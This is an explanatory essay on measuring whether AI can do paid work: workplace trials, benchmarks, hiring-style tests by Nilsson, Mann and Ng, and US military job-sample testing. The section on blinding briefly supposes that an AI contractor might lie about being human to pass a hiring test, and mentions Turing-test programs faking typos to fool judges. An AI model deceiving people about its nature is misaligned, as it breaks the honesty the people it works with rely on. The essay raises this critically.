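# Testing the economic generality of AI through workplace trials

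## What a workplace trial of general AI has to show

In a workplace trial, an AI system does work that an employer would otherwise pay a person to do, and the testers compare its results with a person's. Employers run these trials to decide what to buy. Researchers can also use them to look for general AI if they define it in economic terms, as is common. The charter of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, describes general AI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

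The claim under test is economic generality, the ability to do a wide range of paid work at the standard of the people who now do it. This is measurable in principle, but Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, found that the charter's wording leaves open which occupations count, what quality of work suffices, how much supervision the system may have, and what limits apply to cost and time. Trial designers have to settle all of these, and if they settle them differently, they can reach opposite conclusions about the same system.

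### Tasks, jobs and occupations

A task is one piece of work with a recognisable result, such as answering a complaint about an electricity bill. A job is the set of tasks and responsibilities that an employer gives to one person, such as a post in the electricity company's call centre. In official statistics, an occupation is a class of similar jobs. The call centre post belongs to the occupation of customer service representative, in which about 2.8 million people in the United States worked in 2024, according to O*NET OnLine, the US government's online database of occupations.

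The website lists 13 tasks for this occupation. They include resolving billing complaints and keeping records of conversations with customers, as well as less obvious tasks, such as trying to sell additional services, reviewing insurance policies to see whether they cover a loss, and recommending improvements to products and packaging. Few jobs can include all 13. The electricity company, for example, has no insurance policies to review. An AI that resolves billing complaints perfectly has shown only that it can do one of these tasks.

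Brynjolfsson (2022), in *The Turing Trap*, points out that an AI might read mammograms better than radiologists do and still be poor at the 26 other tasks in the occupation, such as comforting a worried patient. In 2018, he and two colleagues examined 950 occupations and found none in which machine learning could do every task. That result is no guide to present systems, but assessing occupations task by task is still the usual method.

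The O*NET database makes such counting possible. According to O*NET OnLine's overview, it has detailed data on 923 occupations and more than 19,000 task statements. It groups these statements into over 2,000 detailed work activities, then 325 broader ones, then 41 general activities that recur across the economy, such as getting information or resolving conflicts. Most of the data come from surveys of people who do the work. According to the U.S. Department of Labor, occupation experts supplement the surveys in some cases.

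Tasks also have ratings for importance, relevance and frequency. O*NET 31.0 updated these for 205 occupations, according to the O*NET Resource Center's release notes. Researchers can use the ratings to tell an occupation's core tasks from its marginal ones. *GDPval* (2025), a test of AI on professional tasks, used them to identify which occupations are mainly digital. But task statements don't set a pass mark. "Resolve customers' service or billing complaints" doesn't specify how many complaints must be resolved, how fast or at what expense to the company, so a trial has to take its standard from another source.

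### Breadth, performance and independence

Economic generality combines two properties, and a system can have one without the other. *Levels of AGI* (2023), a framework from Google DeepMind, calls them performance, which is how well a system does a given task compared with people, and generality, which is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given level. The comparison is with adults who have the relevant skill, so a system's written English is compared with that of people who are literate and fluent in the language. A "competent" system matches at least the 50th percentile of these adults, and an "expert" system at least the 90th. A general system earns one of these labels only if it reaches that level on most cognitive tasks.

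The framework rates the chess computer Deep Blue's performance at the 99th percentile or above, but only on one game. The ChatGPT of 2023 was much broader. It could attempt nearly any written task, though on most of them the framework rated its performance at or slightly above that of an unskilled person. Systems have improved a lot since then, but performance and breadth are as useful for describing them as before.

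Independence also matters, especially for AI agents, which carry out several steps by themselves using software or other tools. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) adapts a scale from self-driving cars to give six levels of autonomy. At the lowest level, the system can act only as a person dictates. With partial autonomy, it handles a range of tasks while someone stays ready to take control at any time. With intermediate autonomy, it does most tasks alone but relies on a person for critical decisions. It does everything without oversight only at the highest level, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do not regard as a desirable goal in most cases. A payroll program that runs unattended for years lacks economic generality in the full sense because it does only one thing. An AI that drafts contracts, adverts and accounts to a professional standard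 also falls short if somebody still has to read every line.

There is some dispute over whether a system has to be in use before it counts as general. *Levels of AGI* argues that the potential to do the work is enough, since law or custom may keep a capable system out of a workplace. It also concedes that systems may perform worse in deployment than on a test, for example because of an awkward interface. Both points seem right, so a workplace trial can be good evidence about whether an AI is general even if the definition doesn't require one.

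### Benchmarks and field trials

The easiest way to find out whether AI can do a piece of work is to ask experts. In 2022 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, showed 12 computer scientists 13 tasks from vocational examinations and asked how confident they were that AI could do each one. Average confidence ranged from 10% to 92%. The OECD's *Assessing AI capabilities on occupational tests* describes the difficulties with this method. One task called for a three-dimensional computer model without saying what the object was, and experts had to guess at the working conditions. Tasks with short descriptions mostly got higher ratings, perhaps because they were simpler or because the descriptions left out the hard part. The ratings predate ChatGPT and are out of date, but new ratings would have the same problem with descriptions. Having the AI attempt the work avoids it.

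A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, outside a live workplace, on which researchers score AI systems. Every system faces the same tasks, and anyone with access can repeat the test on a new model. But a score covers only what the scoring checks. Hua, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work*, read the test code for 25 public tasks in APEX-SWE, a software engineering benchmark. One task asks for a script that copies a list of users into online storage. Six automatic tests check that the script runs and leaves a non-empty file in the right place, but none compares the file with the list. In 13 of the 25 tasks, work that altered the original data could pass every test, although an employer would eventually notice the problem.

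Benchmarks also tend to leave out working with other people. *Harder Than the Task* (Barres, Barton and colleagues, 2026) found that fewer than a quarter of prominent benchmarks claim to cover any of the difficulties of working inside an organisation, where one person's task depends on another's.

A field trial tests AI on real work, where the result affects customers, colleagues or money. It includes much that a benchmark omits, but workplace conditions are hard to control. If the electricity company gives its AI the simple complaints and leaves the difficult ones to staff, the AI will probably look better than the staff, whatever its ability. Comparing this year's results with last year's is little more reliable, since prices, staff and customers all change.

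Random assignment deals with this. A computer assigns each complaint at random to either the AI or a member of staff. Over many complaints, the two groups become similar in difficulty, in the customers' temper, and in features that nobody thought to record. If the results then differ by more than chance would explain, the difference must come from who did the work. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of research on AI and employment, gives this as the reason randomised trials support conclusions about cause. It adds that laboratory experiments isolate causes more cleanly, while field experiments capture behaviour in actual work settings.

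A trial to find out whether AI can do the work has to randomise the work rather than the people. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) deals with trials that give only some people, chosen at random, access to AI, and these measure whether AI helps workers. Both designs share many hazards. For example, staff in the comparison group may quietly use AI of their own, or the supplier may update the model halfway through. The guidelines recommend monitoring AI use and keeping the same version of the model throughout the trial.

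Even a clean randomised trial covers only one place and one period. Randomisation within a single call centre cannot establish external validity, which is whether the result holds for other tasks, workplaces and times.

### Showing that the AI is good enough

It may be enough for an employer that the AI is not much worse than the staff. A trial can test this by looking for non-inferiority, a finding that the AI is worse than the staff by no more than a set margin. The margin must be set before anyone sees the results, because otherwise it could be chosen to fit them.

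Suppose staff resolve 98% of complaints, the AI resolves 95%, and the employer has agreed to a margin of five percentage points, meaning it will accept an AI that is worse by less than that. If each side handled only 100 complaints, the usual 95% confidence interval, the range of true gaps reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about eight points worse to two points better. The trial has not shown non-inferiority, because the AI could be more than five points worse. It has not shown that the AI is worse either, but a careless report of "no significant difference" might lead readers to conclude that the two are equal. With 2,000 complaints each, the interval narrows to between roughly two and four points worse. The AI is then clearly worse than the staff, but it is also non-inferior, because the whole interval is within the agreed margin.

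### Four choices in every trial

The task sample is the set of tasks chosen to represent a larger body of work. A sample of e-mailed complaints would suit an AI that reads text, but it would leave out telephone work, and every customer service representative in the government's survey reported using the telephone daily. Hua and colleagues warn that a benchmark can sample a small fraction of an occupation's work and still be named after the whole profession.

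The trial also needs a comparator, the person or method whose performance the AI has to match. This might be the average employee, the best one, a new recruit, a person who uses AI, or the software already in place. *Levels of AGI* gives the example of a self-driving car. Comparing it with a driver who has no modern safety aids would be uninformative, because real drivers have them.

The supervision level is how much people check, correct or take over the AI's work during the trial. It includes escalation, which means handing work to a person before it is finished. Suppose the AI receives 100 complaints, escalates the 40 hardest and resolves 57 of the other 60. It has resolved 95% of the complaints it kept, but 57% of all those it received. Human representatives also escalate work (referring unresolved grievances to another department is one of their 13 listed tasks), so escalation is not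 a fault in itself, but reporting only the 95% figure overstates how much of the work the AI completed.

Finally, a trial has to account for failure costs, which are the losses caused by bad results, including the expense of finding and repairing them. A success rate gives a clumsy apology to a customer the same weight as an error that cuts off the customer's electricity in January.

### A worked example

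Suppose that a good result is worth $100 to an employer. A person succeeds 98% of the time and costs $60 per attempt. An AI succeeds 95% of the time and costs $2. The expected value of an attempt, meaning its average worth over many attempts, is:

Expected value = (success rate × $100) − cost of the attempt − (failure rate × failure cost)

This comes to $38 minus 2% of the failure cost for the person, and $93 minus 5% of it for the AI. If a failure costs nothing beyond the lost result, the AI is ahead by $55. But the AI fails three more times per hundred attempts, so its lead shrinks by three cents for each dollar a failure costs, and disappears when a failure costs about $1,830 ($55 ÷ 0.03).

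The last column below adds a hypothetical reviewer who charges $10 to check each AI result and fixes four out of every five failures.

| Cost of one failure | Person | AI alone | AI with reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $38.00 | $93.00 | $87.00 |
| $500 | $28.00 | $68.00 | $82.00 |
| $1,830 | $1.40 | $1.50 | $68.70 |
| $5,000 | −$62.00 | −$157.00 | $37.00 |

The best choice differs between rows even though the success rates are the same, so a success rate alone can't show whether the AI is good enough. *Position* (2026), a paper on predicting AI's effect on labour, calls for evaluations that measure quality, kinds of error, oversight and cost as well as completion rates. Kinds of error matter because the formula above assumes that the AI's failures cost as much as the person's. If each failure by the person costs $500 and each failure by the AI costs $2,000, the person is worth $28 an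 attempt and the AI loses $7 an attempt.

In the first two rows, the AI is the better purchase even though it is worse at the work. Aguilera Briones sees this as the weak point in economic definitions of general AI, because a system can displace a worker by being cheaper and easier to scale without matching the worker's abilities. In the reviewer's column, review pays for itself once a failure costs more than $150, and the AI and reviewer together beat the person in every row. Because that result depends on a human reviewer, it does not show that the AI can hold the job by itself.

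The same arithmetic can set a margin for non-inferiority. At these prices, the AI's success rate can be lower than the person's by up to $58 ÷ ($100 + failure cost) before the person becomes the better choice. That margin is almost ten percentage points when a failure costs $500 and just over one point when it costs $5,000. At $5,000, the employer would lose money even with the person, and would continue only with work that has to be done. The five-point margin in the call centre would be the break-even margin if a failure cost $1,060.

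## Tests that would hire the AI for a job

Three people have each proposed judging AI by whether it could hold down a job: Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher at Stanford University; Ben Mann, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic; and Andrew Ng, founder of the teaching company DeepLearning.AI. Their tests cover whole jobs, or at least several days of connected work, whereas benchmarks mostly cover single tasks.

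A job interview is a poor test of an AI, though it would be quicker than a workplace trial. *Beyond the Turing Test*, an essay from 2023, points out that interview questions require little knowledge of the company, and that the language models of the time did best on such questions. Interviewers also assume that someone who answers well can do related things well. The essay quotes the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who warns that this assumption fails for AI, because a program that performs brilliantly at one thing may be able to do little else. Exams have a similar weakness. Ernest Davis notes in a chapter for the OECD that they were designed to tell people apart, and their results can mislead when the candidate is a machine.

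### Nilsson's employment test

In a 2005 passage reproduced by the Foresight Institute, Nilsson proposed replacing the Turing test, in which a computer tries to pass for a person in a typed conversation, with an "employment test". This test measures progress by the fraction of ordinary human jobs that machines can do acceptably. He gave 22 examples, including receptionist, paralegal, geographer, dishwasher, roofer's helper, and marriage and family counsellor. They came from America's Job Bank, an online list of more than 1,500 jobs, according to his 2008 lecture slides, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*. At least eight of the 22 are mainly manual, so an AI without a robot body would score below two-thirds even if it did all the other jobs perfectly.

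Nilsson expected colleagues to protest that this was far too difficult. He replied that people do all of those jobs, so human-level AI should too.

A high score needn't come from a general system, though, because engineers could also raise the fraction by building a separate program for each job. In the abstract of his paper, Nilsson argues instead for "educable" systems that can learn any of thousands of jobs. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) adopts this as a practical goal for the field.

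An older challenge of his fits that aim better. Nilsson (2010) recalls proposing in 1996 that a robot should run errands in an ordinary office building for a year without returning to the factory for reprogramming. It would have to do whatever the occupants could reasonably expect of a machine with its sensors and limbs, including things its programmers had not anticipated. This challenge is much closer to a workplace trial than the employment test is, because it specifies a place, a period and a limit on outside help.

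Pat Hayes and Ken Ford, two AI researchers whose objections Nilsson discusses, reject human-level AI as a goal. They argue that programs already outdo people in many areas, that aircraft fly without imitating birds, and that the world is not short of human minds. Nilsson answers that employers will always want a cheaper alternative to paying people. That explains why somebody will build such systems, but Hayes and Ford still have a point about measurement, because the employment test does not count useful work that no person can do.

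### Mann's economic Turing test

Mann described his version of the test on Lenny's Podcast in July 2025 and said he had not invented it. An employer contracts an agent for a month or three months to do a particular job. If the employer decides to hire the agent and then learns it is a machine, the agent has passed the test for that role. Mann would repeat the test over a basket of jobs, like the basket of goods that statisticians use to measure inflation.

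Accounts of the test differ on whether the threshold is half of jobs or half of tasks. The transcript *Anthropic's Benjamin Mann* (2025) gives it as "50% of money-weighted jobs". The two thresholds can produce very different results. If every job consisted of ten equally valuable tasks and an AI could do nine of them in each job, it could do 90% of all tasks, but no employer could give it a whole job. In the same interview, Mann mentions customer service software that resolves 82% of enquiries without human involvement, leaving staff to handle the harder ones. By his test, that figure doesn't show that the software could hold a customer service job.

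"Money-weighted" means that a job counts for more if it accounts for more of total pay. If 30 people in an economy earn $150,000 each and 70 earn $50,000 each, the 30 earn 56% of the money. An AI that passed only in their jobs would cross Mann's threshold, even though it couldn't do the jobs of the other 70% of workers. GDPval also used total wages to choose its occupations. Nilsson proposed no weights, so the job of geographer counts for as much as the job of retail salesperson, although there are far more salespeople.

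Mann isn't attached to the exact threshold. He offers it as a sign of "transformative AI", a term he prefers to general AI because it refers to effects on society and the economy. The podcast's page for the episode, *Anthropic co-founder on quitting OpenAI* (Lenny's Newsletter), nevertheless calls it a test for general AI.

### Ng's Turing-AGI Test

In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, Ng (2026) describes a test in which a judge designs several days of work for either an AI or a skilled professional. The work might be training as a call centre operator and then taking calls, with feedback along the way. Like a remote worker without a webcam, the subject gets a computer with internet access and ordinary software such as a web browser and Zoom. The AI passes if it does the work as well as a skilled person.

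The test subject doesn't learn beforehand what the work will be. Ng wants it withheld because developers tune their models, at least indirectly, to any published test set, and because a fixed set covers only a small part of intelligence. But Adams and colleagues warn that a test with poorly specified tasks and surroundings may produce a convincing demonstration that other researchers cannot repeat. Judges could address both concerns by publishing each assignment in full after using it.

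Judges can learn little about an AI's generality from a single assignment. Suppose they draw remote jobs at random, and the AI always passes in the jobs it can do. To be 95% confident that it can do at least 90% of remote jobs, they would need to see it pass 29 times in a row. Real judges would probably choose work they know, or work they expect the AI to fail at, instead of drawing jobs at random.

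| Test | Who picks the work | Who judges | What counts as a pass | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment test (Nilsson) | The tester, from an existing list of jobs | Not stated | The machine does the job acceptably; the score is the fraction of jobs | What "acceptably" means; whether one system must do all the jobs; supervision; cost |
| Economic Turing test (Mann) | The employer, for each job in a basket | The employer | The employer hires the AI before learning what it is; the threshold is half the basket by pay | Which jobs are in the basket; trials per job; help from colleagues; the AI's price |
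| Turing-AGI Test (Ng) | The judge, in secret | The judge, by implication | The AI does the work as well as a skilled person | Number of judges and assignments; marking scheme; how skilled the person is |

Like Mann's threshold, the definition in OpenAI's charter covers "most economically valuable work". But it requires the AI to "outperform" humans, which is stricter than anything in the table. An AI that exactly matched skilled people at every job would pass Ng's test and get full marks on Nilsson's but would not meet OpenAI's definition. "Highly autonomous" also restricts supervision, which the other three leave to the testers. However, "work" could mean either tasks or jobs, and the charter doesn't describe a trial. Mann's basket could supply one if human contractors went through the same trials and the AI passed only if employers kept it more often than the people.

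### The hiring decision as a measure

Mann's test depends on a manager's decision at the end of a contract, and managers don't always keep good contractors. Suppose, for illustration, that they keep 70% of human contractors. An AI that was exactly as good would then have a 30% chance of failing any single trial. With one trial in each of 50 roles, it would pass in about 35, though the number would usually fall between 29 and 41 by chance alone.

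If the roles have equal weight, 35 passes is well above Mann's threshold of 25 out of 50. But an AI that managers keep only 55% of the time would also reach that threshold about four times out of five. Because the threshold is a fixed number, nobody can tell whether 25 passes is good or bad without human contractors in the same trials. An AI that scores 25 could also be excellent in half the roles and useless in the rest, or have an even chance of passing each one.

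A better design would randomly assign contracts to AIs and people, then test whether the rate at which managers keep the AIs is non-inferior, meaning no more than ten percentage points below the rate for people. If the true rate were 70% for both, the testers would need about 330 AI contracts and 330 human ones for an 80% chance of showing non-inferiority. That is roughly seven AI contracts for each of the 50 roles, which a large employer might manage. Showing non-inferiority separately for every role would take about 33,000 contracts, including the human ones.

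Even these numbers are optimistic, because they are correct only if the decisions are independent. The same AI would hold all the AI contracts, so a single weakness, such as losing track of instructions after a week, could make it fail in many roles at once.

Managers also keep or drop contractors for reasons unrelated to their work. They let good ones go when the budget runs out, and keep mediocre ones because recruiting is a nuisance. Random assignment stops this from favouring either side, but it still shrinks the measured gap between the AI and the people. If half of all decisions ignore quality, a 20-point gap in the other half becomes a 10-point gap overall. A poor AI then looks closer to the people than it is, which is a serious fault in a test of non-inferiority.

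Rare failures are even harder to catch. Suppose an AI makes a disastrous mistake about once in 100 months of work. In 97% of three-month contracts, the manager would see no such mistake and could reasonably decide to keep the AI. A company that then hired 100 copies would have about one disastrous mistake a month.

One advantage of a hiring trial over watching what employers buy is that the AI couldn't be hired merely for being cheap, because a manager who believes the contractor is a person would presumably pay a person's rate. *Beyond the Turing Test* instead defines human-level performance on a task as the level at which employers actually stop paying people to do it. It acknowledges that prices, habit and licensing rules can all affect when that happens, though it expects low prices to matter in relatively few jobs. A hiring trial avoids these effects as long as the manager doesn't discover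 that the contractor is a machine.

### Blinding and deception

Keeping the manager from knowing whether the contractor is an AI is called blinding. It looks feasible for a job done by e-mail and shared documents, harder if there are video meetings, and for now close to impossible if the contractor has to come to the office. An AI working by e-mail may still reveal itself by answering every message within seconds, even at three in the morning. Testers could slow it down, but that would hide one of its real advantages. Employers also check identity documents, call former employers and pay wages into a bank account, so the testers would have to invent a person or find a real one to pose as the contractor.

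A trial could avoid the deception of inventing a person if managers agreed in advance to take on several contractors, some of them AIs, and learned which were which only at the end. Patients in drug trials accept a similar arrangement when they agree that they may receive a placebo. But a manager who knows that some contractors are AIs may try to identify them. Ng recalls that programs in the Loebner Prize, a competition that ran the Turing test, needed to simulate human typing errors to fool the judges, and an AI contractor that did the same would be worse at its job.

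Colleagues and customers would deal with the contractor too, so testers would need to get their consent or deceive them. Eventually somebody would ask the contractor whether it was human. A truthful answer from an AI would end the blinding, so the test might reward lying.

Another option is to tell the manager everything and have someone else judge the work. Assessors could compare finished work from AIs and people without knowing who produced each piece. Nobody would have to lie, but the assessors would miss much of what a manager learns in a month, such as whether the contractor asks sensible questions or remembers what was agreed earlier. Ng's test can also run without deception, since the judge can know that the subject may be either a person or an AI. Ng doesn't require blinding and cares more about useful work than about fooling anyone. Blinding would still be useful, because a judge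 who knows which subject is the AI may mark it too harshly or too kindly.

### An AI in a hiring contest

In Parameter Golf, a public contest run by OpenAI, an AI agent competed against people the company might want to hire. Finding talent was one of the contest's stated goals. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* reports that entrants had to build a small language model that predicted unseen text as accurately as possible. The model and its training code had to fit into 16 megabytes, and training could take no more than ten minutes on eight specialised chips. The contest lasted eight weeks and drew more than 1,000 participants.

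The agent, Aiden, belonged to the startup Weco, not to OpenAI. In *How Autoresearch Is Changing ML Research*, Weco's chief executive, Jiang (2026), reports that Aiden set seven of the 47 accepted records in about 22 days. Each was the best score in the competition when Aiden submitted it, and OpenAI independently reproduced the results on the record leaderboard. The most successful human entrant set three, according to a slide in the talk, which AI Engineer (2026) published. These figures count how often an entrant took the lead, so they don't show that Aiden finished with the best model.

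They don't show that it worked alone, either. Jiang traced the ideas behind Aiden's records and found that almost all came from research papers, other participants or related online communities. For one record, Aiden took a technique from a published paper, found that it pushed the model over the size limit, and devised a way of compressing the model to fit, but the score barely moved. Then another participant posted an improvement to how the model splits up text, and after about five days of further experiments Aiden combined all three into a new record. Other entrants borrowed from Aiden in turn. By Jiang's count, at least ten of Aiden's contributions were each cited by ten or more other submissions, while the next person had seven contributions cited by seven or more.

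Many employers would be glad to hire a contractor like that. But Parameter Golf differs from the hiring tests because it was a single problem that a computer could score automatically. Aiden also competed mostly against people using AI, since OpenAI found that the vast majority of entrants mentioned using AI coding agents. That is a harder standard than people without AI, and one that real applicants for such a job would increasingly have to meet.

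## How the US military tested jobs with samples of tasks

Giving a candidate a month's trial in every job would be slow and expensive. A cheaper method is to test the candidate on a sample of each job's tasks and infer how well they would do the rest. The US armed services tried this with people in the 1980s, in the Joint-Service Job Performance Measurement Project. Soldiers, sailors, marines and air force mechanics did parts of their own jobs while examiners watched and scored each step.

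The project was meant to check the services' entrance test, the Armed Services Vocational Aptitude Battery. The services had defended the test by pointing to recruits' results in training. According to the National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991), that defence lost credibility after an error in scaling the test's scores drew Congress's attention. The services then wanted measures as close as possible to actual work. The Committee on the Performance of Military Personnel, which wrote the book, had overseen the project's science since 1983.

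### From a job to a checklist

The Marine Corps already had training standards that divided the basic infantry job into 13 duty areas, such as land navigation, hand grenades and the grenade launcher. Its researchers broke each area into tasks, subtasks and finally steps. The grenade launcher area had five tasks and 12 subtasks. One subtask, a visual inspection, included pointing the weapon down range, setting it to safe and checking for ammunition. An examiner marked each step "go" or "no go", and the subtask's score was the percentage of steps done correctly.

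The infantry test had to fit into about four hours, with 10 to 30 minutes for each duty area. Areas that experts ranked as more important got more time. The researchers then drew subtasks at random until the time was filled. Subtasks that involved more kinds of action were more likely to be chosen.

Before drawing the sample, the services removed subtasks that were dangerous, expensive or uninformative. A full test of tactical skills would have taken about six hours, four of them spent digging fighting holes. The digging was easy to cut, but other cuts removed central parts of a job. The Army's shooting tasks included loading and maintaining weapons but not firing them, and only the Marine Corps kept any live fire. Air Force mechanics explained some jet engine repairs instead of doing them, because a mistake could ruin the engine. The National Research Council was uneasy about whether the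 tests had captured the essence of each job, since the services had partly defined the jobs by what they could test.

The services also had to decide how to combine the scores. Most averaged them, so a strong result in one task could make up for a weak one in another. A tank crew member who scored 100% on the radio, 100% on navigation and 10% on the cannon would average 70%, but few commanders would want someone who did so badly on the cannon. The alternative is to require a pass in every task, which fewer people would achieve.

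### Expert choice or random draw

Some military jobs had as many as 800 tasks, but a test lasting six to eight hours had room for only 15 to 30. In most of the project, experts chose which tasks to include. Supporters of this approach argued that every task had to be important because the test included so few, and that policymakers would reject a test that didn't look like the job. Experts could also choose moderately difficult tasks, on which people's scores differ most. This made it easier to see whether the entrance test predicted performance.

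The National Research Council preferred stratified random sampling, in which testers divide a job's tasks into groups, such as handling messages and maintaining equipment, and then draw tasks at random from each group. Because every task has a known chance of selection, testers can estimate performance over the whole list and calculate the margin of error. If experts choose the tasks instead, testers can draw conclusions only about performance on those tasks. Extending the conclusions to the rest of the job depends on trusting the experts' choice, and Army and Navy panels disagreed considerably about which tasks were critical.

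The Council checked how typical the tasks experts had selected for the Navy radioman job were. A process based on survey ratings and expert review had picked 22 of 124 tasks. On average, 60% of first-term radiomen had performed each selected task, compared with 36% for the full list. That gap is about five times as large as chance would typically produce in a random sample of 22 tasks. Tasks that radiomen did often also tended to be less complicated, so selecting tasks this way could make a test too easy. In this case, the selected tasks were only slightly less complicated than average, and chance could explain the difference.

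The Navy also had trouble when it tried random selection on the same 124 tasks. In *Test of a Probabilistic Sampling Critical Task Selection Model for Performance Testing*, Lammlein, Peterson and Rosse (1988) had two small panels of experienced radiomen decide how much weight to give each task's importance, difficulty and other characteristics. A computer then drew 150 samples of 15 tasks for each panel, with higher-weighted tasks more likely to be chosen. Each panel could reject about a tenth of its samples, and the computer picked one of the rest.

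The weights made almost no difference. Two samples typically had fewer than two tasks in common, about the same as if every task had had an equal chance of being chosen. Each panel disliked its sample. One sample included a task that the Navy was phasing out, and its only preventive maintenance task was one that electronics technicians usually did. The other had six security tasks and only one on preparing messages.

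Both panels' main complaint was that the types of work were out of balance, which was partly their own fault because they had declined to stratify by type. Drawing from the four types in proportion to their size would have given about eight tasks on messages and communications and one or two on secure materials. Lammlein and colleagues recommend stratifying in future, but their more basic objection is that an average over all 124 tasks doesn't describe any radioman's job, because the work differs between postings and no radioman does every task. They would rather test the tasks that matter most to the organisation.

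That is a good objection to judging one sailor by a random sample of tasks, but a weaker one to testing an AI's economic generality that way, because a general system would have to cope with any of the postings. The whole list is therefore the right one to sample from, once testers have removed obsolete tasks and those that belong to other occupations.

The Council also proposed a compromise in which a computer draws many random samples of tasks and discards any that differ too much from the full list in importance, frequency or difficulty. Experts then reject up to about 10% of the remaining samples, and the computer picks the final one at random. This keeps some basis for calculating a margin of error, although doing so exactly becomes difficult.

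### Generalisability theory

However testers choose the tasks, they need to know how many are enough. Generalisability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, offers a way to work this out. Shavelson (1991), in *Generalizability Theory and Military Performance Measurements*, explains that the services needed it because a commander wants to know how someone performs across a whole job but sees only a few tasks, on particular days, marked by particular examiners.

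The theory splits each score into parts. Suppose the average score over all sailors and tasks is 75%, and one sailor scores 61% on a task. The sailor is generally eight points better than average, the task is hard enough to lower scores by ten points on average, and a slightly lenient examiner adds one point. Together with the average, these would give 74%. The remaining 13-point shortfall is the person-by-task interaction, meaning how much better or worse someone does on a task than their general ability and the task's difficulty would predict.

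To find out how large each part usually is, researchers have a group of people do the same tasks in front of the same raters. They then estimate a variance for each part, which is roughly the average of its squared size. The person variance reflects the real differences in ability that the test is meant to detect. Task difficulty doesn't affect the ranking, because everyone faces the same tasks. The interaction does, because a different set of tasks would favour different people. Its effect shrinks as the test gets longer and each person's strong and weak tasks average out. If raters agree with each other, the reliability of a ranking based on *n* tasks is approximately:

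Coefficient = person variance ÷ (person variance + person-by-task variance ÷ *n*)

A coefficient of 1 means any other sample of tasks from the job would rank people the same way. A coefficient near 0 means the ranking is mostly luck. If the person variance is 1 and the person-by-task variance is 6, a test with six tasks has a coefficient of 1 ÷ (1 + 1), or 0.5. With 24 tasks it is 1 ÷ (1 + 0.25), or 0.8, and reaching 0.9 would take 54 tasks.

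Those example variances are close to what the Marine Corps found. It tested 150 infantrymen at Camps Lejeune and Pendleton on 35 units of work. The Navy tested 26 machinist's mates on 11 tasks in a ship's engine room, including reading gauges and operating equipment. In both studies, two retired members of the service marked the work. The table gives the National Research Council's estimates, rescaled so that the person variance is 1.

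| Source of variation | Machinist's mates | Marines, Lejeune | Marines, Pendleton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Task difficulty | 1.5 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| Person-by-task interaction | 4.1 | 6.2 | 7.4 |
| Rater, including pairings with person or task | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Everything else | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Number of tasks or units | 11 | 35 | 35 |
| Coefficient for ranking people | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.78 |

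The Navy's coefficient was only 0.19 for a single task, so watching a sailor do one task shows little about how that sailor compares with others across the job. The Council calculated that 18 tasks would raise the coefficient to 0.80, which it regards as good. The calculation assumes that the extra tasks come from the same pool as the first 11. If experts pick the pool, the coefficient applies to the kind of task they pick, and not necessarily to the rest of the job.

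Another Marine Corps result supports this. The reliability of infantrymen's scores was about 0.90 when they took the same test twice, but fell to 0.78 when they took two versions with different tasks. The marines were fairly consistent on any given task, but their strengths differed from task to task.

The raters agreed almost perfectly, and some observers suspected that they were adjusting their marks to match. The Council thinks there was probably some cooperation, but not much. It attributes the agreement mainly to the checklist, which leaves little room for opinion about whether someone has put a weapon on safe. Markers of school essays disagree more. One rater per task could therefore be enough in an AI trial for work that breaks down into clear steps, but a legal argument or an advertising campaign would probably need several.

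### Testing one AI instead of many people

The coefficients above describe how well a test ranks people. If the test subject is a single AI system, there is nobody to rank and no person variance. The aim is to estimate the AI's average performance over the whole job, and the main uncertainty comes from which tasks happened to be in the sample. For a random sample from a long list, this uncertainty is:

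Standard error = standard deviation of the AI's scores across tasks ÷ √*n*

Task difficulty now matters as much as the interaction, because an easy sample raises the AI's score without raising any other candidate's. The variances in the Navy study imply that one sailor's scores had a standard deviation of about 19 percentage points across tasks. If an AI's scores varied as much, a test on 11 random tasks would have a 95% confidence interval of about 13 points either way, so an AI that scored 80% could have a true average anywhere from 67% to 93%. With 100 tasks, the interval would be about four points either way.

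It helps if people do the same tasks as the AI, since a hard sample then lowers their scores too. With the Navy's figures, 11 tasks and a large group of people, the interval for the gap between the AI and the average person would still be about 11 points either way. Running the AI 50 times on those tasks would hardly narrow it, because the repeated runs would give no information about how the AI does on other tasks.

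These figures may be too optimistic, because an AI's abilities can be more uneven than a person's. Testers, like job interviewers, assume that someone who does the tested things well can do related things too. That assumption is unsafe for AI, so Stuart Elliott, who led an OECD project on measuring AI, argues in the OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1* (2021) that testers need to check things they would rarely test in a person, such as common sense.

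Random sampling reduces the need for this assumption, but only for tasks that are on the list. Removing tasks for the military's reasons would be risky in an AI trial. The Navy's panels objected to some tasks because hardly anyone did them badly. Such a task is useless for ranking sailors, but an AI might fail at it, and an employer would want to know. Similarly, an examiner might assume that a marine who handles a rifle well can also fire it, but would have to test a robot on both.

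### The OECD's expert ratings

In the OECD's 2022 study, computer scientists rated how well AI could do on occupational tests, but no AI took the tests. According to Staneva, Rüschoff and Ackerman, the organisers selected 13 tasks from final examinations in German vocational training and from tests that certify or license workers. The tasks covered six occupations, including dental assistance, nursing, metalwork and cosmetology.

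According to the OECD, at least seven of the 12 experts agreed on nine of the tasks, judging that AI could do four and could not do five. But some experts were much more optimistic than others, with average confidence across all the tasks ranging from 30% to 73%. The military's examiners had agreed almost perfectly, but they were watching people work, while each of the OECD's experts had to imagine an AI system and predict what it would do. Some wondered whether to assume a general-purpose AI or one built for the task, perhaps too expensive for any employer.

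In a second round two months later, experts assessed nine of the tasks in more detail. They rated AI on the abilities each task required, such as sensory perception or logical reasoning, and then rated the level a human worker would need. Many found the categories vague and the scale confusing. The OECD concluded that work tasks combine too many abilities for this kind of rating and looked for other uses for the tasks.

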